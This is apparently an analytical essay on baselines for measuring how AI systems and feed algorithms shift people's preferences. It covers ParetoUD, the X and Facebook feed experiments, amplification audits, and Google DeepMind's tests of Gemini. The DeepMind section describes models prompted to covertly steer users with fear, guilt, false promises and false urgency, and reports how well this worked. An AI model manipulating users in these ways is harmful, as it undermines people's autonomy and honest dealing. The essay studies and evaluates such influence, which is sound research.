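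ParetoUD is also very cautious. In four of the five main examples, it led to the do-nothing policy. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the dynamic-reward model, object that it would probably often recommend inaction in real settings too. Inaction always meets ParetoUD's floor, but Pareto efficiency can then exclude it, so they go too far in adding that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. In an example in the appendix, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided, cook and teacher selves all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD requires the AI to encourage one of the careers, but it doesn't determine which.

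The floor applies to every reachable state of mind, so objections that a person would have only if the AI changed them can rule out an action. Suppose an assistant could remind Bob to get vaccinated, and he would welcome the reminder now but would hate it if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the assistant could turn him into one, that state of mind is reachable, and the objection he would then have rules out the reminder. An assistant without that power would be free to send it. So the more ways an AI has to manipulate people, the less it is allowed to do to help them, even if it never manipulates anyone.

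Yet the do-nothing baseline can also permit harm. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he values this shortfall at −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. By his original standard, this is a success worth 0. The anxious Charlie, who has missed his higher target and worries about dehydration, values it at −5. ParetoUD still recommends making him anxious. Every reward function scores drinking two units above drinking one, but none compares being anxious with being calm, because each applies one Charlie's outlook to both outcomes.

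Carroll and colleagues describe the floor as guaranteeing no harm to any version of the person. Charlie's case shows how narrow that guarantee is, since it covers how each version would judge the two policies but not which version he has to live as.

### Eight objectives and no clear winner

The full comparison covers eight objectives, the four above and four others. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, and final reward scores every step by their preferences at the end. Myopic reward counts only the next step. Privileged reward uses whichever preferences the designer considers correct, such as those of an ideally informed version of the person.

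The table gives the best policy for Bob, Derek and Diana. Bob starts in his natural state here. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
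| Final reward | Convert him | Make him a poet | Nudge her |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen |
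| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

An AI optimizing real-time reward converts Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, but short-sighted systems are not necessarily safe. In the clickbait example, the damage to trust comes later, so a short-sighted feed does not account for it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A recommender may pick each video greedily but use a prediction of how long the user will stay in the session. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the same policy as planning for the long term.

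They conclude that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Each example only has to produce one failure to support this, so it doesn't matter much that the examples are tiny or that their authors picked the rewards. For the same reason, the examples don't show how often the failures would occur with real people. The failures arise even though the model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how the AI's actions change them.

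The examples of Bob and Diana pose a deeper problem for the choice of baseline because they have the same mathematical structure. In both, the person objects to the AI's action beforehand and approves afterwards. Each of the first seven rows that gives a definite answer therefore treats the two alike, as does ParetoUD. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would be less sure about Diana, whose energetic self may be the better judge. If they are right, no formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards can get both cases right. All three uses of the do-nothing policy protect Bob, and they leave Diana on the couch for the same reason.

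Carroll and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between adding value cautiously, at the risk of favouring inaction, and deciding openly which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still somewhat optimistic, because people help each other change in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it. If inaction is the only policy that meets the minimum standard, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

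### Doing nothing, for a chatbot

Carroll and colleagues admit that a do-nothing action may be hard to define in practice, and recommend extra caution about influence when it is. In their clickbait example, they made news the do-nothing action because a site that ranks posts by upvotes might show it by default, but they call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". If they had picked clickbait instead, the natural course would have been for users to become disillusioned. A feed that showed only news would then have counted as influencing its users, and the constraint would have required the feed to disillusion them.

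For social media, there are familiar candidates for the do-nothing policy, such as a chronological feed or no platform at all. Choosing one for a chatbot is harder, because a chatbot acts only when someone writes to it, and even not responding is a kind of reply. The choice also depends on the length of a step. If a step is one token, the fragment of text that a language model produces at a time, doing nothing means ending the reply. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, it means leaving a message unanswered.

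A hypothetical nurse talks to a chatbot most evenings about whether to leave her job and retrain as a teacher. For the chatbot, doing nothing could mean any of four things.

Silence is the most literal reading of "do nothing", but it's far from neutral. If the chatbot stops replying while she is talking about how unhappy she is, she may feel rejected, and that may change her wish to leave. The do-nothing policy avoids this shock by being silent from the first message. She would then presumably give up within minutes and go elsewhere, so over several months silence would have much the same effect as having no chatbot.

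A user who gets a refusal at least knows that no answer is coming, but she may also infer something about her question. If the chatbot says it can't discuss leaving a job, she may conclude that the idea is riskier than she had thought. A baseline built on refusals would treat her new caution as natural.

A plain answer, which sets out the facts about pay and training without encouragement, is closer to what she asked for, but somebody still has to decide which facts come first and what counts as encouragement. Suppose that after three months her wish to leave would stand at 52 out of 100 without the chatbot, 65 with plain answers and 70 with the chatbot's actual answers. The induced shift is 18 points compared with no chatbot but only 5 compared with plain answers, because the plain-answer baseline already includes most of the chatbot's effect. This baseline is useful to a developer who wants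 to know what a warmer tone does, but it would mislead anyone trying to measure the effect of the whole product.

The last candidate baseline is the absence of the product. Kanwal and Tran's model helps to distinguish this from silence. It has one variable for the AI's action, $a_t$, and another, $m_t$, for the structure of the interaction, which includes how the system presents information and asks for input. A silent chatbot removes the action but leaves the app on her phone, with its text box and suggested questions. Removing the product also removes the interaction structure.

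This reading fits the floor best. Carroll and colleagues say the floor should make people better off than "the status quo of the system not existing", although their formula represents that status quo by an action the system takes. The reading also seems right for the evaluator, whose purpose is to find preferences the AI hasn't shaped. Used as a constraint, it would make the chatbot nearly useless to the nurse. She came for help making up her mind, but the chatbot would have to leave her wishes as they would have been if she had never used it.

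Even this baseline is unstable, because without this chatbot she might ask a friend, a search engine or a competing chatbot. The friend may have been talking to a chatbot too. Tomašev and colleagues, who build on Kanwal and Tran's ideas, simulate a population in which everyone has an AI assistant and people's values also move towards those of their neighbours:

$$\Delta V_{\text{social}} = w_{\text{soc}} \left( \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} V_j - V_i \right)$$

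Here $V_i$ is one person's values, $N_i$ is the set of that person's neighbours, and $w_{\text{soc}}$ is the strength of the pull. If we switched off one person's assistant in this model, the neighbours' assistants would still affect that person through the social term. To see how that person's values would develop without any AI, we would have to switch off everyone's assistants. The difference between these two "no AI" baselines would presumably grow as more people use AI.

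### An alternative to matching inaction

Kanwal and Tran keep the dynamic-reward model's central idea that the AI's actions can change a person's preferences, but they don't ask the AI to match or beat inaction. Their AI tries to increase the person's estimated well-being over the whole interaction, within limits on how it may change the person. An endorsement limit requires that the person not look back on the interaction with too much dissatisfaction. The person judges this as they are at the end, so a thoroughly converted Bob would not complain. Kanwal and Tran intend other limits, including budgets for how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, to address manipulation.

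Another limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving and a long-term commitment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how strongly the layers disagree at each step, $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the most total conflict the designer will tolerate. The formula contains no do-nothing policy, so a designer could apply it to the nurse's chatbot without deciding what counts as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran describe $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ as the amount of conflict the system may induce, but the sum includes all of the person's conflict, whatever caused it. The nurse was torn between her patients and her own exhaustion before she opened the app. To hold the chatbot responsible only for the conflict it added, the designer would have to estimate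 how torn she would have been without it.

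## X's feed experiment: the chronological feed as the baseline

Nobody can observe the nurse's life without the chatbot, but researchers can get closer with a news feed by giving similar people the feed with and without its ranking algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The default "For you" feed used an algorithm to select and order posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The "Following" feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The experiment used this chronological feed as its baseline.

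### Switching on and switching off

The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them a small amount to stay on it for about seven weeks. About half of each starting group therefore had to switch, which created two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. In total, 4,965 people finished.

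Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of attitudes to policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm off was 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

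The table gives raw results for some of the questions. Some rows cover fewer people because not everyone answered the Ukraine questions or shared their account name.

| | Algorithm off throughout | Switched on | Algorithm on throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Average share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
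| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The algorithm's measured effect on opinions of Zelensky depends on which feed people started with. Among people who started with the chronological feed, comparing those who switched to the algorithm with those who didn't gives a shift of about seven percentage points. The same comparison among people who started with the algorithm, between those who kept it and those who switched it off, gives less than one. Both comparisons are randomised and use a chronological feed as the baseline.

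The three groups that had the algorithm at some point also look similar, and the group that kept it off has the lowest figure in every row. This is consistent with the algorithm having a lasting effect, but it is weaker evidence than the two randomised comparisons because people chose their original feeds.

We can't use people's starting preferences as the baseline for these attitudes, because the researchers asked about policy and current events only at the end of the experiment. We don't know whether the people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative over the summer, or whether those who stayed on the chronological feed became less conservative. Some of the questions also measure beliefs as much as preferences. A person's view of a criminal investigation depends partly on what they think happened, whereas their ranking of policy priorities is close to a statement of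 what they want.

### How the algorithm gets into the chronological feed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%), and fewer posts from news outlets (11.3% versus 26.7%).

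People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They kept following the same accounts, so the chronological feed still showed them those accounts' posts.

After seven weeks, the researchers also compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had kept it off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the first group's feeds, an increase of about 60%. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. Only a minority of participants supplied this data, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the result is direct evidence that several weeks of algorithmic ranking can change what a chronological feed contains.

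A person's chronological feed is therefore still influenced by the algorithm if the algorithm helped to choose the accounts in it. Switching the algorithm off today gives us a baseline of being without it from now on, rather than never having had it. Like a stepwise baseline, this takes earlier influence as given. A platform could truthfully report that switching off its algorithm changes nobody's opinions, even if the algorithm had shaped those opinions over the previous five years.

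The control condition in the switch-on experiment probably also included many people who had previously used the algorithmic feed, since that feed was the default and people had to choose the chronological one. How long ago they had switched is not reported.

### Persistence, or different people?

The two switches might have had different effects for reasons other than persistence. One possible reason is chance. The switch-on result comes from only 1,206 people, so the size of that effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. But the switch-off group, which showed no effect, had 3,759 people, so a lack of participants is a poor explanation for the null result. If the effects were symmetrical, switching off should have moved people by about −0.12 standard deviations. Based on the published estimates and p-values, the actual result differs from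 that by about 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

A more serious possibility is that the two groups contained different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for hard news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in these respects, the asymmetry remained. They also used people's background characteristics to predict which feed each person would have started on, but this prediction did not explain who responded to the algorithm.

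These checks cover only what the researchers measured. Someone who turns off a default may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently when moved to an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The persistence explanation must also account for why switching the algorithm back on affected people again, if most of those on the chronological feed had once used the algorithmic feed and its influence lasts. The algorithm may have changed since they left. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, and someone who had left the algorithmic feed years earlier would have missed whatever it had begun to promote since. The earlier influence may also have faded, in which case a long enough period without the algorithm would give a cleaner baseline than seven weeks did.

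Even if the effect does persist, the follow lists may not fully explain it. People who have formed an opinion may keep it whatever their feed shows. Switching the algorithm off changed the mix of posts, with more from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but opinions didn't move. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people respond most to accounts they have chosen to follow. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from opinions lasting on their own, because it didn't randomise the follow lists.

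These explanations imply different readings of the switch-off comparison for the three quarters of participants who began on the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm's influence persists after it is switched off, the comparison misses most of what the algorithm has done to them. If the algorithm never influenced them much, the comparison is right and the shift of 0.12 applies only to the unusual minority who had opted out. An experiment could help decide between the explanations by switching the algorithm on for a random group, then switching it off again for half of them. Gauthier and colleagues gave each person only one assignment, so they observed nobody going through both changes.

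The persistence explanation seems more likely, because the change in follow lists is visible in randomised data and the demographic checks showed no sign of the alternative. But the figure of 0.12 should not be applied to all users of X, because the effect appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents and Democrats changed little. The researchers also warn that their sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

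### Switching off Facebook's algorithm, or leaving Facebook

An earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the ranking algorithm off. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change cut time on the platforms by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69% and reduced uncivil posts by 43%. The researchers detected no effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

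These results match those from the switch-off half of the X experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues offer the same explanation for both. The Facebook users had built up their friends, pages and groups while the ranked feed was running, so the chronological feed may have preserved much of the ranked feed's influence. The Facebook researchers didn't switch the algorithm on for any group, so their study couldn't test this explanation.

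The null result may have other explanations. The project's leaders suggested that three months may have been too short, or that people get their political information from too many other places. The choice of questions may also matter. On X, opinions about current issues changed, but polarization didn't move in either direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such opinions shift more quickly than political identities do. The platforms' algorithms also promote different content. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked one, whereas on X it contained less.

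The ranking algorithm could also affect the chronological group through their friends. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people in this group often saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked. If the ranked feed leads a friend to share an angry article, the article appears in the chronological feed too. Some of the time people no longer spent on Facebook and Instagram went to TikTok and YouTube, so the baseline included less of Meta's ranking but more of those platforms' recommendation algorithms.

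Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects that a chronological feed is an odd alternative to test, because the pool of available posts makes sense only with ranking. Someone who has joined dozens of groups, relying on the algorithm to hide most of their posts, would get all of them in order of arrival. A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post more often, which may be one reason news outlets took up so much of it on X. It therefore still favours some content, even though it has no model of the user's tastes.

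Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline feed by paying people to leave the platform. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this in France during the 2022 presidential election and reviews similar studies elsewhere.

| Experiment | Main political results of leaving Facebook |
|---|---|
| US, 2018, one month | Less polarization between parties, less political knowledge |
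| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019, about a week | More hostility towards other ethnic groups, less news knowledge |
| US, 2020, six weeks | Small, statistically insignificant effects on affective polarization and news knowledge |
| France, 2022, several weeks | No overall effect on polarization, less news knowledge |

Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving a platform sometimes changes political attitudes when turning off its algorithm doesn't, which they see as support for their account. People who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they followed, while people who only switch feeds still see them. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook lowered net self-reported votes for Trump, though the result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

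The support is weak because the results differ even in the direction of the effect on polarization. The Bosnian experiment took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. The researchers suggested that people who stayed on Facebook may have seen expressions of regret from other ethnic groups, while people who left talked mostly with members of their own. If that is right, the baseline was a week of conversations mostly within people's own ethnic group, and it left them more hostile than Facebook did.

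Arceneaux and colleagues also note that these experiments simulate quitting Facebook in a world where everyone else still uses it. In the 2018 US study, many participants who quit turned to entertainment instead of seeking out news. Quitting also doesn't erase earlier influence. Someone who adopted an opinion from a ranked feed in 2016 can still hold it after quitting in 2020.

Compliance was also a problem in France. Midway through the study, only about 36% of the people paid to deactivate Facebook said they never checked their feed, although some may have misunderstood the question. The study therefore partly compared using Facebook with using it less.

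### Measuring amplification

Most audits of feeds measure what people see, not how they change. Auditors say that an algorithm amplifies some kind of content if people see more of it with the algorithm than they would under a baseline, which is nearly always a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, defined amplification for a set of tweets $T$ as

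$$A(T) = \left( \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw } T}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw } T} - 1 \right) \times 100\%$$

A value of 0% means $T$ reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means it reached twice as large a share of the group with ranking.

The study's chronological group was a random 1% of users whom Twitter excluded when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and who never received that feed. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to a "never had the algorithm" baseline. In the 2020 data, Twitter's algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. In Canada, for example, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%.

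Even these users weren't fully isolated from the ranking, because they saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted. Huszár and colleagues therefore expected their figures to understate the true effect. Twitter's algorithms outside the main feed could also have affected whom people followed. And the company had used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the baseline had helped shape the system it was compared with. The study measured only exposure. A survey of both groups' opinions might have supplied the comparison that later experiments lacked.

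Outside auditors don't have access to such a group, so they compare two feeds from the same user. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected ten tweets from the ranked feed and ten from the chronological feed for each of 806 Twitter users. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. The chronological feed was meant to hold constant the users' "deliberate" choices of whom to follow, so that any remaining difference would come from the algorithm.

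The X experiment casts doubt on that separation. If the algorithm led users to some of the accounts they follow, part of its influence is present in both feeds, and comparing them misses it. This kind of audit can still measure what the ranking adds today, but it probably understates the effect over the years.

Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one also doesn't show whether users wanted the difference. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of automated audits, that an algorithm may only reflect preferences it has learned from users' behaviour. Someone might follow a newspaper but want to see only its angriest columnist. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants which tweets they wanted to see, and built a third timeline from the answers. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected. The third timeline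 contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one, though perhaps more content that users already agreed with. It provides a different baseline, based on what people say they want. The algorithm may have influenced those wishes too, and the timeline could only include tweets from the other two feeds.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, replaced the human users with AI. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election. A language model decided what each account liked and followed, according to a fixed description of an imaginary person. Each account used both feeds, and the researchers calculated amplification from the share of posts of each kind:

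| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 1.5 |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 4.5 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 3.5 |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 5.4 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −0.4 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, and ranking the amplified categories by it nearly reverses their order. Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but political posts took up the most additional space. A high amplification figure can therefore mean that the algorithm added a lot of something, or that the baseline contained very little of it. The averages also hide large differences between users. Amplification of toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning accounts and close to zero for right-leaning ones.

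The imaginary people can't be persuaded of anything because their descriptions never change. The audit is therefore good at isolating the platform's behaviour, but it can't detect a change in preferences caused by the feed. Morosini and colleagues also caution that their figures don't isolate the effect of ranking, because the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

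The follow lists are a problem here too. Each account first chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so X's recommendations had shaped the chronological feed before the audit started. The accounts could also follow people they found in the algorithmic feed, whose posts would then appear in the chronological one. Morosini and colleagues expect such spillovers to make the two feeds more alike and their estimates too low.

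### What random exposure would change

A baseline of randomly chosen posts wouldn't depend on whom anyone follows. Suppose that 30% of the posts in a user's ranked feed are conservative, both in January and in July. Between those months, the conservative share of her chronological feed rises from 20% to 25% as she follows some accounts that the ranked feed showed her. In a random sample of posts from the whole platform, the share stays at 15%.

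| Baseline | Amplification in January | Amplification in July |
|---|---|---|
| Her chronological feed | +50% | +20% |
| Random posts | +100% | +100% |

Amplification has fallen by more than half when measured against the chronological feed. But the user sees as many conservative posts as before, and the algorithm has also changed whom she follows. An auditor who used only this baseline might conclude that the platform had improved.

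The chronological baseline counts every account she follows as her own choice, including those the algorithm led her to. The random baseline avoids that mistake but counts even the accounts she chose herself as amplification. If she joined X to read conservative commentators, a feed that shows her many of them is doing what she asked, and we learn little about the algorithm from the figure of 100%.

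None of these feed experiments showed real users random posts, so it is unknown how their opinions would have developed with a random feed. Users would presumably still have followed accounts they came across, but chance would have determined which accounts those were. Like the simulated random feed that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, a random feed for real users would remove the algorithm's objective but not the effects of exposure.

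Researchers can use a model of a whole platform to test feeds that no company has offered, but the model may still reflect what users were shown in the past. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. One part determines which politicians and news outlets each user sees, and another determines which of them the user retweets. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers showed each user only the accounts that user had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

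In the simulation, this feed spread users' attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different accounts overlap more. An experiment that measures individuals would not detect such changes in the public debate as a whole. But the retweets that determined the feed came from a month in which Twitter's algorithm was running, so the baseline already contains the algorithm's influence.

Pisani and colleagues did not simulate random exposure, but their model could approximate it if they removed the weight it gives to similar users, to those users' past preferences and to how often each account posts. Everyone would then see much the same mix of accounts, whatever they had retweeted before. However, the model also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet in the previous month, so they would ignore any new accounts a random feed showed them.

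## Google DeepMind's manipulation tests: one-sided information cards as the control

A chatbot has no chronological setting to use as a baseline, so researchers must decide what the control group gets instead of a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a set of cards that argue for one side. The paper reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

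### Three ways of hearing one side

Participants rated a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and then rated it again. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as ending US federal funding for public broadcasters. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

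For each participant, the researchers picked a side to promote and promoted it in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- Explicit steering. The participant chatted with a model that had instructions to win them over and to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.
- Non-explicit steering. The model again had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
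- Cards. The participant talked to nobody and turned over six cards. On policy, all six argued for the chosen side. In finance and health, three praised the chosen option and three criticised the other one.

The card group therefore shows what happens without the AI, but not what happens without persuasion.

### From ratings to odds ratios

A participant's first rating determined how the researchers scored the second. People who started at exactly 50 or already leaned towards the promoted side were counted only if they strengthened their belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, for example, had to reach 80. People who started on the other side were counted only if they flipped, which meant crossing the midpoint. Each person's change is thus measured from their own starting preference, and the card group provides the baseline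 for how often people change.

These cut-offs discard a lot of information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

The researchers then compared each AI group with the card group using odds ratios. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly steered model and 328 didn't, so the odds were 0.96. In the card group, 99 did and 489 didn't, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing 0.96 by 0.20 gives an odds ratio of about 4.76 (using unrounded odds), where 1 would mean no difference. As shares, 49% of the model group and 17% of the card group strengthened their belief, so strengthening was about three times as likely with the model, not nearly five times.

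Participants also had two chances to act on their final view. They could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser. They could also use money from their bonus to donate, invest or buy a trial of the supplement. In the table, "n.s." marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
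| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 (n.s.) |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 (n.s.) | 1.07 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.52 | 1.16 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 (n.s.) | 1.38 | 1.02 (n.s.) |

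The effects on behaviour are smaller than most of those on belief. In finance, participants could invest their bonus in whatever mix of funds they had finally chosen, so the ratio of 1.52 shows that the model made them more willing to invest, but not that they followed its advice.

By these figures, the AI was most persuasive in finance and least in health, though that ranking depends on the information cards used as the control. In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) likewise calls the AI least effective at manipulating people on health.

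### Strong cards and weak cards

An invented example shows why. People start at 40 on two topics, and their average ratings then rise by the number of points in the first three columns.

| | No information | One-sided cards | Chatbot | Chatbot compared with no information | Chatbot compared with cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Topic B | 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

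On topic A, the chatbot induced a shift of 11 points relative to no information, but only 2 relative to the cards. The choice of control also changes which topic looks more dangerous, because the chatbot moved people further on topic A but exceeded the cards' effect by more on topic B.

Something similar happened in the real studies. These are the shares of people who changed, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios:

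| Outcome | Condition | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| | Explicit steering | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| | Explicit steering | 49% | 65% | 55% |

The explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs most often in health and least often in finance, but the odds ratios relative to the cards rank the domains in the reverse order. The odds ratio in finance, 4.76, is so large mainly because the finance cards so rarely strengthened beliefs. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first on both measures, but the order of policy and health depends on which measure is used.

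Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger cards may partly explain the weak results in health. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions in finance or the search results in policy. They also suggest that safety training made the model rigid on health topics, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful there.

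We can't treat the raw shares as the AI's total effect either. Some people, particularly those who started near 50, would have given a different second answer without any new information, and none of these studies included a group that received nothing. The lack of such a group also affects how we can interpret the odds ratio of 0.73 in health. Half of the people who talked to the non-explicitly steered model strengthened their belief, compared with 58% of those who read cards. The model may still have strengthened beliefs compared with giving people nothing, but less than six short reviews did.

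There is still a good argument for using cards, because Google DeepMind runs these tests partly to find out whether people could misuse a model to manipulate others. A propagandist without a chatbot could still print leaflets, so the relevant measure is how much the chatbot adds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same reasoning to weapons, comparing the model's help with what someone could find on the web. But the cards should then be about as persuasive as a determined propagandist could make them, and in finance they probably weren't. The comparison with cards also leaves out too much of the chatbot's effect for someone who wants to know how far an hour with it might change their mind.

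### Was it the manipulation?

The card comparison doesn't show whether manipulative cues caused the persuasion, because participants in both AI groups also had a conversation. The non-explicitly steered model is a better baseline for testing the effect of the cues. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the explicitly steered model's replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of the non-explicitly steered model's, but the two models didn't differ significantly on any policy outcome.

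In the health studies, the explicitly steered model flipped 55% of the people who began on the other side, and the non-explicitly steered one flipped 41%. The instruction to manipulate made the most difference in the domain where the AI did worst against the cards. Manipulation itself may not explain the gap, though. Participants also rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, against 2.78), so the instruction may simply have produced a better conversation. This is hard to check because the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies.

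A developer deciding whether to release a model can also use its previous model as a baseline. In an earlier UK test with 610 participants, Google DeepMind found that both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. It concluded that the new model was not close to the level that would trigger an alert. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would have the weakness of a stepwise baseline, since each release could be slightly more persuasive than the last without standing out. Testing every model against the same cards would reveal the accumulated change.

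### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit in principle and with money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate.

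Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that results on AI manipulation from one region may not hold in another. These comparisons are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because they pool all three conditions, including the cards, and the paper gives no odds ratios by country. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions whatever they had read, the AI's effect relative to the cards could be the same in all three countries. The materials also varied, since each country had its own set of policies and India had its own funds.

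### What other experiments give the control group

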